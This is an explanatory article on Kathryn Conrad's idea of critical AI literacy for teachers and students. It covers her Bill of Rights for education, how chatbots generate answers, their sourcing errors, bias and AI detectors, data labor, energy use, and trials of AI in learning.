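# Kathryn Conrad's critical AI literacy for teachers and students

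## What does Kathryn Conrad mean by critical AI literacy?

Kathryn Conrad uses "critical AI literacy" to mean knowledge of how AI systems work, what they do well and badly, what harms they involve and whose interests lie behind them. She wants teachers and students to have that knowledge before they decide whether to use AI at all.

Conrad is a professor of English at the University of Kansas who came to critical AI literacy from literature. AAC&U's *Katie Conrad*, a biography from the American Association of Colleges and Universities, describes her as a scholar of Irish and Northern Irish writing whose recent research concerns how technology mediates human experience and shapes political and ethical relationships. She also writes an occasional newsletter on technology and culture, Pandora's Bot. In a podcast interview, When Experts Attack!'s *AI is an elephant in the classroom* (2023), she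 recalled teaching with chatbots in 2015 to get students thinking about how people relate to machines. She also mentioned having worked a little in surveillance studies.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the terms "generative AI" and "large language model" into everyday use. Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, images or other media in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Conrad uses the term "generative AI" with reservations because the industry prefers it. She thinks the linguist Emily Bender's alternative, "synthetic media machines", is more apt.

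Within weeks of the release, commentators were announcing the death of the student essay and urging teachers to bring chatbots into class. Conrad responded with an essay, "A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education" (the Blueprint). The journal *Critical AI* put it online in July 2023, ahead of its 2024 issue, because the editors "were keen to get it out" while people were arguing about AI in schools, as Conrad explained in eCampus News' *Author outlines a 'Bill of Rights' for AI in education*. In *Sneak Preview*, the advance text of the Blueprint, Conrad (2023) describes teachers who had just come through the pandemic and now had to rewrite assignments and honesty policies with little training or guidance. She adds that the companies selling the tools had not consulted teachers or their students.

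### Four kinds of knowledge

Conrad defines critical AI literacy in one sentence of the Blueprint. She writes that it includes understanding how automated or generative systems work, their limits, the "affordances and opportunities" they offer, and every kind of harm they are known to do to society and the environment. In design, an affordance is something a tool makes it possible to do.

Under the third item, a teacher who knew every objection to ChatGPT but none of its potential uses would not meet the definition. This requirement is easy to overlook because the essay is so critical of the technology industry. In the When Experts Attack! interview, Conrad likewise called the technology "obviously awesome" and blamed its problems on the companies and economic conditions that produced it. She hoped that universities would help build alternatives with interfaces made for education and ethically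 obtained training data. The Blueprint also states that it does not seek to banish large language models.

Corporate power, by contrast, does not appear in the four-part sentence, and neither does hidden labor, the often poorly paid work of people who label data and rate or filter a model's outputs. Both are included through the harms, which Conrad lists earlier in the essay: companies copying creative work without consent, the spread of stereotypes, surveillance, the exploitation of crowdworkers, environmental damage, and a concentration of power in a few corporations. She then writes that teaching critical AI literacy includes "making this larger context visible to students." Quoting only the four-part sentence makes her definition seem milder than she intended.

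Elsewhere the Blueprint uses the phrase slightly differently, to cover how people behave toward one another as well as what they know. In one place, critical AI literacy "requires honest conversations between all stakeholders", so that a student can ask why an assignment calls for a particular tool. In another, it means that everyone involved recognizes that software for detecting AI writing makes mistakes.

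Conrad credits the term "critical AI literacy" to Maha Bali, a specialist in teaching and technology at the American University in Cairo, according to Al Majalla's *AI is a wolf in sheep's clothing, says expert*. The Blueprint cites Bali's blog post of April 1, 2023, and Bali also commented on Conrad's earliest draft. Bali may not have been the first to call for critical AI literacy, since *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024), which she co-authored, cites a 2021 work alongside her blog post.

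Bali's use of "critical" is clearer. In the passage that Gupta and colleagues quote from the post, the word has several senses. It means skepticism and questioning, as in critical thinking. It also means attention to social justice, including the inequalities that a technology may worsen or create, as in critical pedagogy, a tradition of teaching concerned with inequality. And it means critique of a system's potential harms and of the accuracy of its output. Bali added that there is no single right way to use AI, only what works "within the parameters of your situation".

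Conrad's four items overlap with all of this, but the two versions differ. Bali lists five elements of critical AI literacy in a later post, which Davis reproduces in part in *Bookmarked Where are the crescents in AI?*. One of the five is writing effective prompts. Conrad's definition doesn't include this, so a teacher could satisfy her definition without becoming good at getting results out of a chatbot.

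### Why the definition sits in a list of rights

Conrad defined critical AI literacy under the heading "Professional Development", as the content of training that schools and universities owe their teachers, whereas most definitions of a literacy appear in a curriculum or a set of learning goals. Her model was the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" of October 2022, which held that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, control over their data, notice that an automated system is in use, and a human being to turn to when it goes wrong. The principles were non-binding, and Mollenkamp (2022) reported in *What the White House 'AI Bill of Rights' Means for Education* that critics immediately called them "toothless".

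Conrad found the document while talking with other educators on social media about their responsibilities and looking for a way to start a wider conversation. She told When Experts Attack! that she loved the principles but then clicked through to a page of caveats. She was also disappointed that Congress was already paying for ChatGPT licenses and that the White House had invited the big technology companies to discuss regulating themselves. In the Blueprint she asks for the five principles to become enforceable law and adds a further set of rights for education. She began with principles because teachers had until then only reacted to each new product after its release.

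The Blueprint's rights for educators start with a say before their institution buys or installs an AI system that affects its educational mission. People who know the relevant field should be able to question the vendors and consultants promoting the system. Teachers should also help write the institution's AI policies and have institutional support for training in critical AI literacy. Conrad argues that they can't be expected to add this training to their workloads without that support. The Blueprint does not promise pay. In the interview a few months later, she spoke of "incentivizing" such training for people with limited time, and by 2025 she and a co-author were explicitly asking for funding and professional credit.

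These provisions depend on one another. A teacher on a purchasing committee can contribute little without knowing how to tell a sound claim about a product from a sales pitch, and that skill is of little use if the district has already signed the contract.

The students' half of the list is closer to the White House original. Students should get clear guidance on which tools they may use for which assignment, and should be able to ask about it without arousing suspicion. Conrad told When Experts Attack! that students had said they were afraid to ask, and that they disagreed about whether the absence of a policy meant they could use AI. Students should know when a teacher or institution uses an automated process to grade them, and should always be able to have a human do it instead. If a teacher accuses them of misusing AI, they should get a conversation, a chance to show their work, and an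 appeal, and the standard of evidence should be the same as in any other misconduct case.

The Blueprint allows students to opt out of assignments that may expose their creative work to surveillance or to unpaid use by a company. Conrad has heard the objection that students already give their data away all day. She answered in the interview that a student whose apartment has been robbed should not then get an assignment to leave the door open. She also went further than the Blueprint, favoring a way for students to opt out of using generative AI in general.

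The provision that matters most for the meaning of the term is "Autonomy", one of the educators' rights. Teachers may decide whether and how to use AI in their own courses, as long as they respect the students' rights, and no one may penalize them for declining. Conrad grants that teaching about AI is increasingly important, but adds that a commitment to critical AI literacy "does not imply any mandatory student use of an automated system." A class can study how a chatbot produces its answers, who filtered its training data and what it gets wrong without any student opening an account.

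The same provision protects AI enthusiasts, because a school that forbade all AI would breach it just as a school that required AI would. Conrad told the podcast that she wanted guidance and protection across the board, but did not want "a blanket policy anywhere".

Conrad's list is not binding, which is the fault she found with the White House document. In April 2026, nearly three years after her list went online, the American advocacy group Student Defense (2026) released a "Student AI Bill of Rights" for colleges and described it as the first of its kind for the higher education sector.

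### How the wording changed

Conrad first restated what she means by critical AI literacy in March 2024, in a short chapter called "Teaching Critical AI Literacies". She wrote it with Lauren Goodlad, a professor of English and comparative literature at Rutgers who edits *Critical AI*. The chapter was for *AI and Digital Inequities*, a collection from NORRAG, an education policy network in Geneva. The term is now plural, and its audience has grown from teachers and students to citizens at large. Goodlad and Conrad want citizens to know how AI works, what independent research has found about its "proven uses and benefits", and how it affects society, culture and the environment.

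They also describe the knowledge this literacy requires as a broad understanding of a system's logic, its core functions and the political economy it operates in, meaning who owns it, who pays for it, who profits and who regulates. It is "not a question of learning how to code" or of any other specialized skill. Including political economy makes explicit what the Blueprint had left to the surrounding context. This emphasis predates the chapter. In slides for a July 2023 library webinar, posted by SENYLRC (2023), a library council in New York State, critical AI literacy begins with recognizing AI as "a political economy that concentrates power".

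The chapter is also more skeptical of AI's benefits than the Blueprint was. It replaces "opportunities" with proven uses and has teachers weigh "known harms against supposed benefits". Goodlad and Conrad call the advantages of requiring AI in class "wholly speculative". It was fair to challenge vendors this way in early 2024, but the approach sets a higher standard of evidence for benefits, which must first pass independent research, than for harms, which count once someone has documented them.

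Their conclusion is more flexible than that language suggests. They accept direct use of chatbots in fields such as data science but see "no absolute requirement" for it in teaching research and writing. They think the decision should depend on a course's purpose. An automated coding assistant, they write, may do little harm in an advanced computer science class but could be devastating in one that teaches basic competence.

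In 2025, Conrad and Sean Kamperman, a colleague at Kansas, published a fuller account, "Building Critical AI Literacy", in the journal Thresholds in Education. They quote the four-part definition from 2023 word for word and add that critical AI literacy emphasizes how AI technologies "are situated in larger systems of power". In their view, the question of whom and what generative AI serves should come before any discussion of whether to bring it into teaching. They say this mainly to distinguish their approach from training in AI skills.

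Conrad and Kamperman also explain the word "critical", apparently because people kept misreading it. They use it in the research sense of "carefully evaluating" and also to mean "vital". They write that it does not necessarily mean fault-finding, though they think there are many faults to find. Being critical in this sense means studying AI without taking the industry's promises or predictions of doom at face value. Their approach remains close to Bali's commitment to social justice, since they describe it as compatible with critical digital pedagogy, which examines power relations in physical and online classrooms. They think their approach puts more emphasis on what generative AI is and how it works.

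Conrad and Kamperman report a complaint that so much attention to ethics casts AI in too negative a light and discourages teachers from exploring what it could do for them. They reply that nearly all the online platforms people now take for granted also involve moral compromises, and that a conversation about AI is a chance to reconsider those platforms too. This is a reason to extend the scrutiny beyond AI, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint, which was about balance. Their essay catalogs the harms in a dense paragraph with dozens of citations, while the possible benefits come up mostly in passing, in descriptions of the tools that teachers tried. The definition includes both, but a teacher working from the essay alone would be much better prepared to address the harms than the benefits.

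Finally, Conrad and Kamperman add that teachers need "a solid technical understanding" of how large language models work, and that without it ethical choices about whether and how to use AI "become impossible". This is compatible with the 2024 remark about coding, since a person can understand how a model predicts text without being able to program one. But "impossible" is too strong. Someone can make an ethical choice to refuse a chatbot because of how its maker treated the workers who filtered its data, without knowing how the model works.

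Conrad and Kamperman then give a better argument, that people without basic technical literacy fall more easily for hype. They admit that they had not yet given technical literacy enough room in their own teaching and planned to build it in more deliberately. They don't say how much understanding counts as solid.

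## What does it teach about AI systems, and do those claims hold in 2026?

Conrad and Kamperman want teachers to understand how large language models work, but their essay explains this only briefly. Conrad's allies at Critical AI @ Rutgers give a longer account in *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2025), a guide for instructors that Goodlad and Sharon Stoerger first drafted in 2023 and many others have since expanded. The guide recommends Conrad's Blueprint as a framework for teaching, but she isn't responsible for its claims. The group updated the guide for fall 2025, but parts of it quickly became outdated.

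### From training text to an answer

Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given the start of a passage, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's error is usually measured by a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right token. At 20 percent the penalty is about 1.6, and at 70 percent it is about 0.36. Over trillions of tokens the average penalty falls, and the weights come to reflect grammar, style and many facts, because these help to predict text.

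At this stage the model can continue a passage but is unreliable at answering questions. Developers therefore have people write sample answers for it to imitate, and have others pick the better of two answers. They use those choices to train a second model that scores answers, then adjust the chatbot toward high-scoring ones. In recent years they have also trained models heavily on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The Rutgers guide covers prediction and human feedback but not this last kind of training, which matters for its claims about mimicry.

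To produce an answer, the chatbot picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Kansas is", and the model gives Topeka 70 percent, Wichita 20 percent and ten other towns 1 percent each. (These figures are invented, and a real model would give Topeka a much higher probability.) In 100 samples, about 30 answers would be wrong, and about 20 of those would be Wichita. The number of errors in each batch of 100 would usually be between 21 and 39.

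The wrong answers would read as smoothly as the right ones because the same process produces both. "The capital of Kansas is Wichita" is a well-formed sentence about a real Kansas city, and nothing in the sampling step checks whether it is true. Once Wichita is in the text, the model predicts what follows. It might add that Wichita is the largest city in the state, which is true and makes the mistake more convincing.

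Developers can make sampling favor the likelier tokens. One common setting is temperature. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Topeka then rises to about 92 percent, and the expected errors fall to about 8 in 100. Always choosing the likeliest token would remove the errors altogether, but if the model had ranked Wichita first, it would make every answer wrong. Critical AI @ Rutgers stresses that chatbots are probabilistic, meaning that the same question can get different answers. That is true at their usual settings, but making the answers consistent would not necessarily make them correct.

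### Mimicry and creativity

In their 2024 chapter for NORRAG, Goodlad and Conrad call generative systems "probabilistic mimics" that parrot the most frequent patterns in their training data. They write that the systems' core function is "plausible mimicry, not creativity or trustworthy information access". Strictly, this describes what the systems are for. The claim is wrong if read as a limit on what they can produce, which is how many readers will take it.

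According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems in October 2026, with full solutions to 63 percent and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it got results on fewer than one in ten. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21 percent were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) recounts that on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's internal models. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have copied the solutions from their training data.

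One mathematician's reaction suggests that the mimicry claim is only partly true. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite techniques, along with a paper he wrote with Sabine Braun, in two of OpenAI's solutions. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another, and Sauer was used to applying it in unexpected places. The model had applied it to two problems that in his view "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative". Both did draw on people's published work, as Goodlad and Conrad would expect, but seeing that a known technique fits an unrelated problem is a large part of what mathematicians count as creativity. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers could use them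 to do new things.

The claim holds up better for everyday writing. Critical AI @ Rutgers cites a CNBC report from May 2024 that young job-seekers were sending companies hundreds of identical cover letters. This is to be expected when many people make similar requests of a system that favors likely wording. Unlike a proof, a cover letter also doesn't have to pass a check that pushes it away from the typical.

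Goodlad and Conrad's main argument about student writing doesn't depend on the mimicry claim. They say that students write to engage critically with their own research and thinking, which is true however good the chatbot's essay is. The Rutgers guide also asks why students should become editors of "mediocre text". That objection depends on how well current models write, so it weakens as models improve.

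### Search and sources

One of the guide's main lessons is that generative AI tools are not search engines. A search engine indexes pages and links to them, while a language model generates text from patterns in its training data. Goodlad and Conrad went further in 2024, writing that chatbots cannot properly identify their own sources even when connected to the internet.

The distinction is right for the model but out of date for many products built on it. Many chatbots now search the web, add text from the pages they find to the user's question, and generate an answer with links. The guide acknowledges this in a note, in which the Rutgers group warns that a linked page may not be the source of the statement beside it. That warning is more useful than the flat claim that chatbots don't search. A student who hears that claim in class and then watches a chatbot search the web has reason to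 doubt the rest of the lesson.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), measures how often the links and answers go wrong. For the report, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent, including false claims wrongly attributed to a broadcaster. Gemini had sourcing problems this serious in 72 percent of its answers, while each of the others had them in less than 25 percent. In its press release, EBU (2025) also reported major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 percent of answers.

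These figures contradict the word "cannot", since most answers had no significant sourcing problem. But the error rates are still far too high for anyone to cite a chatbot's answer without checking it. The systems were already improving. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37 percent in the later one, though this comparison covers only BBC news. All of these tests predate the models of late 2026, so their results are poor estimates of today's error rates.

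The errors are also hard to spot. Critical AI @ Rutgers describes a 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 news articles but signaled a lack of confidence only 15 times. As in the Kansas example, the wrong answers sounded like the right ones. So there is still good reason to teach students to trace claims to their sources, and links make this easier because students can open the page and see whether it supports the sentence.

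### Bias and AI detectors

Goodlad and Conrad say that generative systems reproduce the biases and gaps of their training data. Their example is image generators that return stereotyped or absurd pictures for requests involving Africa. The Rutgers guide cites a 2024 study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associated speakers of African American English with stereotypes as negative as any recorded among people before the civil rights movement. It also cites research that found stereotypes about Muslim-associated names even after attempts to remove a model's bias. Models still pick up bias this way because developers still train them on human text and human ratings. But developers have replaced the models in these studies, so the results are a good reason to test a current chatbot but can't show how biased it is.

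Conrad and Kamperman include biased AI detectors among the known harms of AI, citing a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. That study, which is also a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), tested seven detectors on essays by people taking an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but they were almost always right about essays by American eighth graders.

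Liang and colleagues traced the difference to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. People with a limited vocabulary tend to choose predictable words, as chatbots do. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the non-native writers' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, false alarms dropped sharply. An honest student could therefore look less suspicious by using the tool that the detectors were meant to catch. Simplifying the eighth graders' vocabulary increased false alarms.

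In a newer and much larger test, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. They measured false alarms on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 to be confident that people had written them. The rates ranged from zero to 100 percent. Four simple detectors based on word predictability flagged almost everything. Of the other nine, four flagged fewer than 1 percent of the manuscripts and five flagged between about 17 and 93 percent. Professional editing by a person cut one detector's false alarms from 16.7 to 7.6 percent but raised another's from 25.2 to 31.6 percent.

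Some detectors, then, hardly ever misjudge non-native writers, so it is no longer accurate to say that detectors in general do. Those detectors may still be unreliable, because a detector can avoid false alarms by missing most AI writing. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native writers, so they could not measure bias against non-native writers. They also tested freely available research tools, which may behave differently from products that schools buy, such as Turnitin. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

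Autistic writers may also be at risk of false flags. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The gap is small, and the detector is old. They also report that Turnitin responded to Liang's findings by saying its own false alarms differed significantly by language background only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

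The Blueprint's demand for a conversation and an appeal before any punishment still makes sense even if detectors have improved since 2023. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest work, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays will still flag about 100 of them.

### Hidden labor

Goodlad and Conrad write that generative systems exploit the crowd workers who improve them. Critical AI @ Rutgers says that there are millions of these low-paid workers and that some are traumatized by disturbing material. The best-known evidence is Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in Time, which the guide cites, as do Conrad and Kamperman. Perrigo found that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognize such text.

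That work ended in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the wage shouldn't be taken as typical of the whole industry in 2026. AI companies now also pay programmers, lawyers and scientists far more than that to write and grade difficult material, but that doesn't mean conditions have improved for people who label abuse or sort images. The guide gives no recent wage figures, but it refers teachers to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a community-based research project about this labor.

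The Rutgers group also argues that this labor produces "the illusion but not the reality" of human-like intelligence, but this doesn't follow. People's ratings shape a model during training, but annotators don't write the replies it gives users, and no annotator could have supplied proofs that mathematicians didn't have. The labor matters because people do it, often for poor pay, whether the resulting system is weak or strong. So a class can discuss what a company owes these workers without first settling how intelligent its chatbot is.

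### Energy

The Rutgers guide cites an estimate that asking ChatGPT for information takes on average ten times as much energy as using a search engine. Such comparisons usually put a chatbot request at about 3 watt-hours and a Google search at 0.3, a figure Google published in 2009. Newer estimates for chatbots are much lower. The research group Epoch AI put a typical ChatGPT query at about 0.3 watt-hours in February 2025, and Google reported 0.24 for the median text request to Gemini that August. At either rate, a student who asked 20 questions a day would use about 2 kilowatt-hours a year, while an average American household uses roughly 10,000.

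The tenfold claim is therefore out of date for short text questions. It may be too low for other uses, because generating video or having a model work for hours on a programming task takes far more energy than a short answer. The comparison with search is also less clear now that Google puts AI-generated summaries in its results.

Total demand from data centers can rise steeply even as each answer uses less electricity, because use may grow faster than efficiency improves and companies also need power to train new models. Critical AI @ Rutgers reports that data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023. It cites a projection that by 2028 AI alone could use as much electricity each year as 22 percent of American households. Greenpeace expected the power demand of AI data centers to be eleven times higher in 2030 than in 2023. These projections date from 2024 and 2025, so a class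 should check them against newer measurements.

The totals support the guide's suggestion that an environmental science course study the water, energy and metals that chatbots require, but they give an individual student little reason to feel guilty about asking a question. Energy use is a better argument in decisions about new data centers and power plants, where the quantities are large.

### Schools as a market

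Conrad and Kamperman write that technology companies have made education a key target market, and events in 2025 supported this claim. That spring, OpenAI offered college students in the United States and Canada two free months of its paid ChatGPT service, advertising it as help with final exams. Within weeks, xAI matched the two months, and Google offered students more than a year of its premium service. In July, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $23 million for an academy where the American Federation of Teachers would train teachers to use AI. Conrad and Kamperman worry about this sort of arrangement, warning that without support from schools, teachers may find only training shaped by companies that profit from adoption.

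The Rutgers group's explanation for this interest in schools has held up less well. The group argues that schools matter to investors because generative AI is struggling to find "a firm foothold in business, professional work, and everyday life". The part about everyday life was already wrong in fall 2025, since ChatGPT had passed 400 million weekly users that spring. For business, the guide relies partly on a survey in which only 5 percent of companies' pilot projects were speeding up revenue, and on OpenAI's projection that it would burn through $115 billion by 2029. But a company can lose a lot of money despite strong demand if its service is expensive to provide. Business spending on AI has since grown so much that a lack of demand no longer explains why AI companies seek schools as customers.

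The guide also mentions a simpler motive for AI companies to sell to schools, which is that students are their future customers. That gives teachers a reason to question a sales pitch even when the company is doing well elsewhere. The growth in business use of AI weakens another of the guide's arguments, that schools are trying out on students what most businesses are not ready to try on their customers. A teacher who wants to keep chatbots out of a course now needs to argue from what the course is meant to teach.

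## How does it differ from training people to use AI?

Critical AI literacy leaves open whether people should use AI, while AI skills training assumes that they will and tries to make them better at it. Both are often called "AI literacy", which makes them easy to confuse. In their 2025 essay in Thresholds in Education, Conrad and Kamperman complain that most workshops and courses that followed ChatGPT's release teach the tools "with barely a side helping of critical reflection". Kamperman calls this "upskilling" in the University of Kansas' *New guide helps educators build critical AI literacy*.

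One of the essay's two examples is a definition from a 2022 literature review by Matthias Laupichler and colleagues, who consider people AI-literate if they can understand, use, monitor and think critically about AI applications, even if they can't build them. The other is a framework from Barnard College in New York, in which people learn first to understand AI, then to use it, then to analyze and evaluate it, and finally to create it. Conrad and Kamperman find such approaches useful but object that Barnard's framework turns critical thinking into a step toward using and building AI.

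They are right about Barnard's order, but both examples leave more room for criticism than the essay suggests. Laupichler's definition includes critical reflection, and Barnard's third level covers the ethics of developing AI as well as using it. The clearer difference is in how the definitions treat people who choose not to use AI. Someone who knew a lot about chatbots but had never learned to use one would not meet Laupichler's definition but could still meet Conrad's.

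Programs from AI companies are closer to what Conrad and Kamperman criticize. OpenAI's 2023 guide for teachers, "Teaching with AI", offers sample prompts for tasks such as planning lessons. It also explains how ChatGPT works, where it fails, how it can be biased and why AI detectors are unreliable. In 2024 OpenAI and the nonprofit Common Sense Media released a free one-hour course for schoolteachers that also covers privacy and responsible use. The American Federation of Teachers' company-funded academy announced hands-on workshops in tasks such as drafting lesson plans, and the union promised to cover safety and ethics too.

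These programs teach some ethics, and their material on bias and detectors overlaps with Conrad's. But OpenAI did not list hidden labor, copyright or energy among the topics for its guide. A company that sells a chatbot also has little reason to help teachers decide whether they would be better off without one.

### Is wide use inevitable?

Conrad and Kamperman trace the emphasis on using AI to technological determinism, the assumption that a technology's spread is inevitable and that people can only adapt. They quote Cynthia Breazeal, an MIT professor who works on an AI curriculum for schools, who says that "the AI genie is out of the bottle" and that every student who will use a computer needs AI literacy. They compare such claims to those of the early 1990s, when enthusiasts expected personal computers and the internet to solve education's equity problems.

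Antonio Byrd, a writing scholar at the University of Missouri-Kansas City who spoke at the 2024 institute, argues that earlier alarms about a literacy crisis imposed outside agendas on the classroom more than they empowered teachers and students. Byrd sees the same pattern in the alarm about AI literacy. *Promoting Equitable Teaching During the AI Literacy Crisis* (Byrd, 2025) gives the example of Eureka Labs, a company whose founder hopes to bring AI teaching assistants to all eight billion people on Earth. Byrd objects that such plans treat teaching as a technical problem and ignore how the tools affect teachers and students.

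Governments have their own agendas. MIT Learn's *AI Literacy Part 1* (2026) notes that in 2024 California passed the first state law requiring AI literacy instruction. It also quotes a 2025 federal plan that recommends AI in schools partly to "bolster the United States as a leader in AI", which is a national goal rather than an educational one. But people with an outside agenda can still be right about what students need to learn.

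AI use is widespread. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), and people of college age send nearly half of its messages. In a Pew survey from early 2026, more than half of American teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork. The models have also improved, as the mathematical results of 2026 show, although some critics had expected the technology to stall. In *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?*, a paper from a 2025 conference, Sano-Franchini (2026) doubted that an AI-filled future was inevitable, partly on the mistaken grounds that the models were "not improving".

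The better version of the argument is that wide use of AI doesn't settle whether students should, for example, write their history essays with a chatbot. Cars are widely used too, but that isn't a reason to have students drive in gym class. Wider use does strengthen the case for teaching about AI, so Breazeal's remark supports Conrad's kind of course as much as a course in prompting.

### What "ethical use" leaves out

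Conrad and Kamperman write that when people are trained to use AI, "ethical use" usually means knowing when to use it and when and how to disclose that use. They object that this leaves out the ethics of how companies develop, train and deploy the systems. A student could follow every disclosure rule without learning that people had labeled violent text for low pay to make the chatbot fit for public use.

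Maha Bali, the Cairo specialist whom Conrad credits with the term "critical AI literacy", shows why disclosure is a limited remedy. In Teaching in Higher Ed's *Cultivating Critical AI Literacies with Maha Bali* (2024), she points out that a student who honestly cites a chatbot still gives no credit to the people whose work it rephrases. If the student asks about white supremacy culture, the answer may draw on the writer Tema Okun without naming her. The student then can't find out who Okun is or that she later objected to how people were using her work.

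In the pamphlet *The Roots of this Tree are Rotten!*, California librarians Mitchell and Quiñonez go further and argue that "there is no ethical use possible". Their main reason is that companies built the tools from stolen work, and they count 54 lawsuits as of October 2025. They call the copying "blatantly against the law", but a federal judge had ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, though its keeping of pirated copies was not.

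Even if the copying was wrong, that alone doesn't show that everyone who uses the product shares the blame. People also disagree about whether buyers share the blame for how clothes and phones are made. Conrad and Kamperman claim that people should know a system's origins when they choose whether to use it, not that the origins should decide the choice. This is their strongest argument against skills training, because it holds however useful or popular AI becomes.

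### Does learning need friction?

Conrad and Kamperman first apply "productive friction" to the adoption of AI. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had spoken of reducing friction for users. Conrad and Kamperman want to add some back, so that teachers stop to consider harms that training sessions tend to play down. Kamperman also applies the idea to learning, suggesting that people probably learn to control a text through the effort of writing. Researchers can test that claim by letting some students use AI and then giving every student an exam without it.

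In a 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had 839 high school students in Turkey practice mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, or with only their books and notes. During practice, students with plain GPT-4 did 48 percent better than those with books and notes, and students with the hints did 127 percent better. On an exam without AI, the plain GPT-4 group did 17 percent worse than the books-and-notes group, while the hints group did about the same as the books-and-notes group.

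The exam loss was 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. The result fits Kamperman's view, since students who could ask for answers learned less. But the hints, which still required students to make an effort, did not raise exam scores either, even though they greatly improved performance during practice.

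Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a class built around active learning in an undergraduate physics course at Harvard. According to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more with the tutor, in less time, and were more engaged and motivated. The researchers designed the tutor to take students through problems one step at a time, so it saved them time without doing the work for them.

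The result hardest to reconcile with a simple view of friction comes from a study of ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic, and let half of the lab groups use AI. On a test without AI straight afterward, students allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 standard deviations) and wrote better essays without AI.

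These students had spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Most of those who used AI had asked it to explain things. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9 percent of the users as having AI do the work for them, and a week later those students' essays were no longer better. This group would be about seven people, and they had chosen to use AI this way, so the comparison is weak. The experiment also rewarded good performance and set a fixed period for study. At home, a student can have ChatGPT write the essay and spend the remaining half hour on something else.

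Students outside the laboratory may well delegate more. The editors of the issue that published Conrad and Kamperman's essay describe Anthropic's 2025 study of a million student conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In nearly half of the most common kinds of conversation, students sought direct answers or shortcuts.

The largest trial tested AI that instructors had designed for their own courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using AI at once and which would start a term later. Many instructors built coaches that asked questions, or tutors for practice and exam preparation. Some had students interview simulated customers or managers.

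Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The plausible range was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Li and colleagues found no clear change in engagement or satisfaction, and they could not tell which designs had worked. They credit the result to letting instructors decide, but no class in the trial received a centrally designed tool for comparison. Still, most of the instructors used productive friction by making students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

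So AI doesn't have to weaken learning, and a teacher who bans it to preserve effort may be giving up a benefit. The danger is in letting AI do the part of the work that the course is meant to teach. For example, Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. None of these trials followed people who learned to write with AI over several years, so Kamperman's example of writing remains largely untested.

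One of Conrad's readers raised a different objection, that the word "friction" concedes too much to the industry. It still implies that education is a journey, which people normally want to make as quickly and smoothly as possible. The reader preferred to compare education to weightlifting, where the weights end up back on the rack but the athlete has changed. Conrad replied that she was thinking of education as friction against other systems, such as the companies that profit from surveillance, but the reader was not persuaded. The weightlifting comparison explains the trials better because it focuses on what the student practices rather than how hard the task feels.

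### Do the tools save teachers time?

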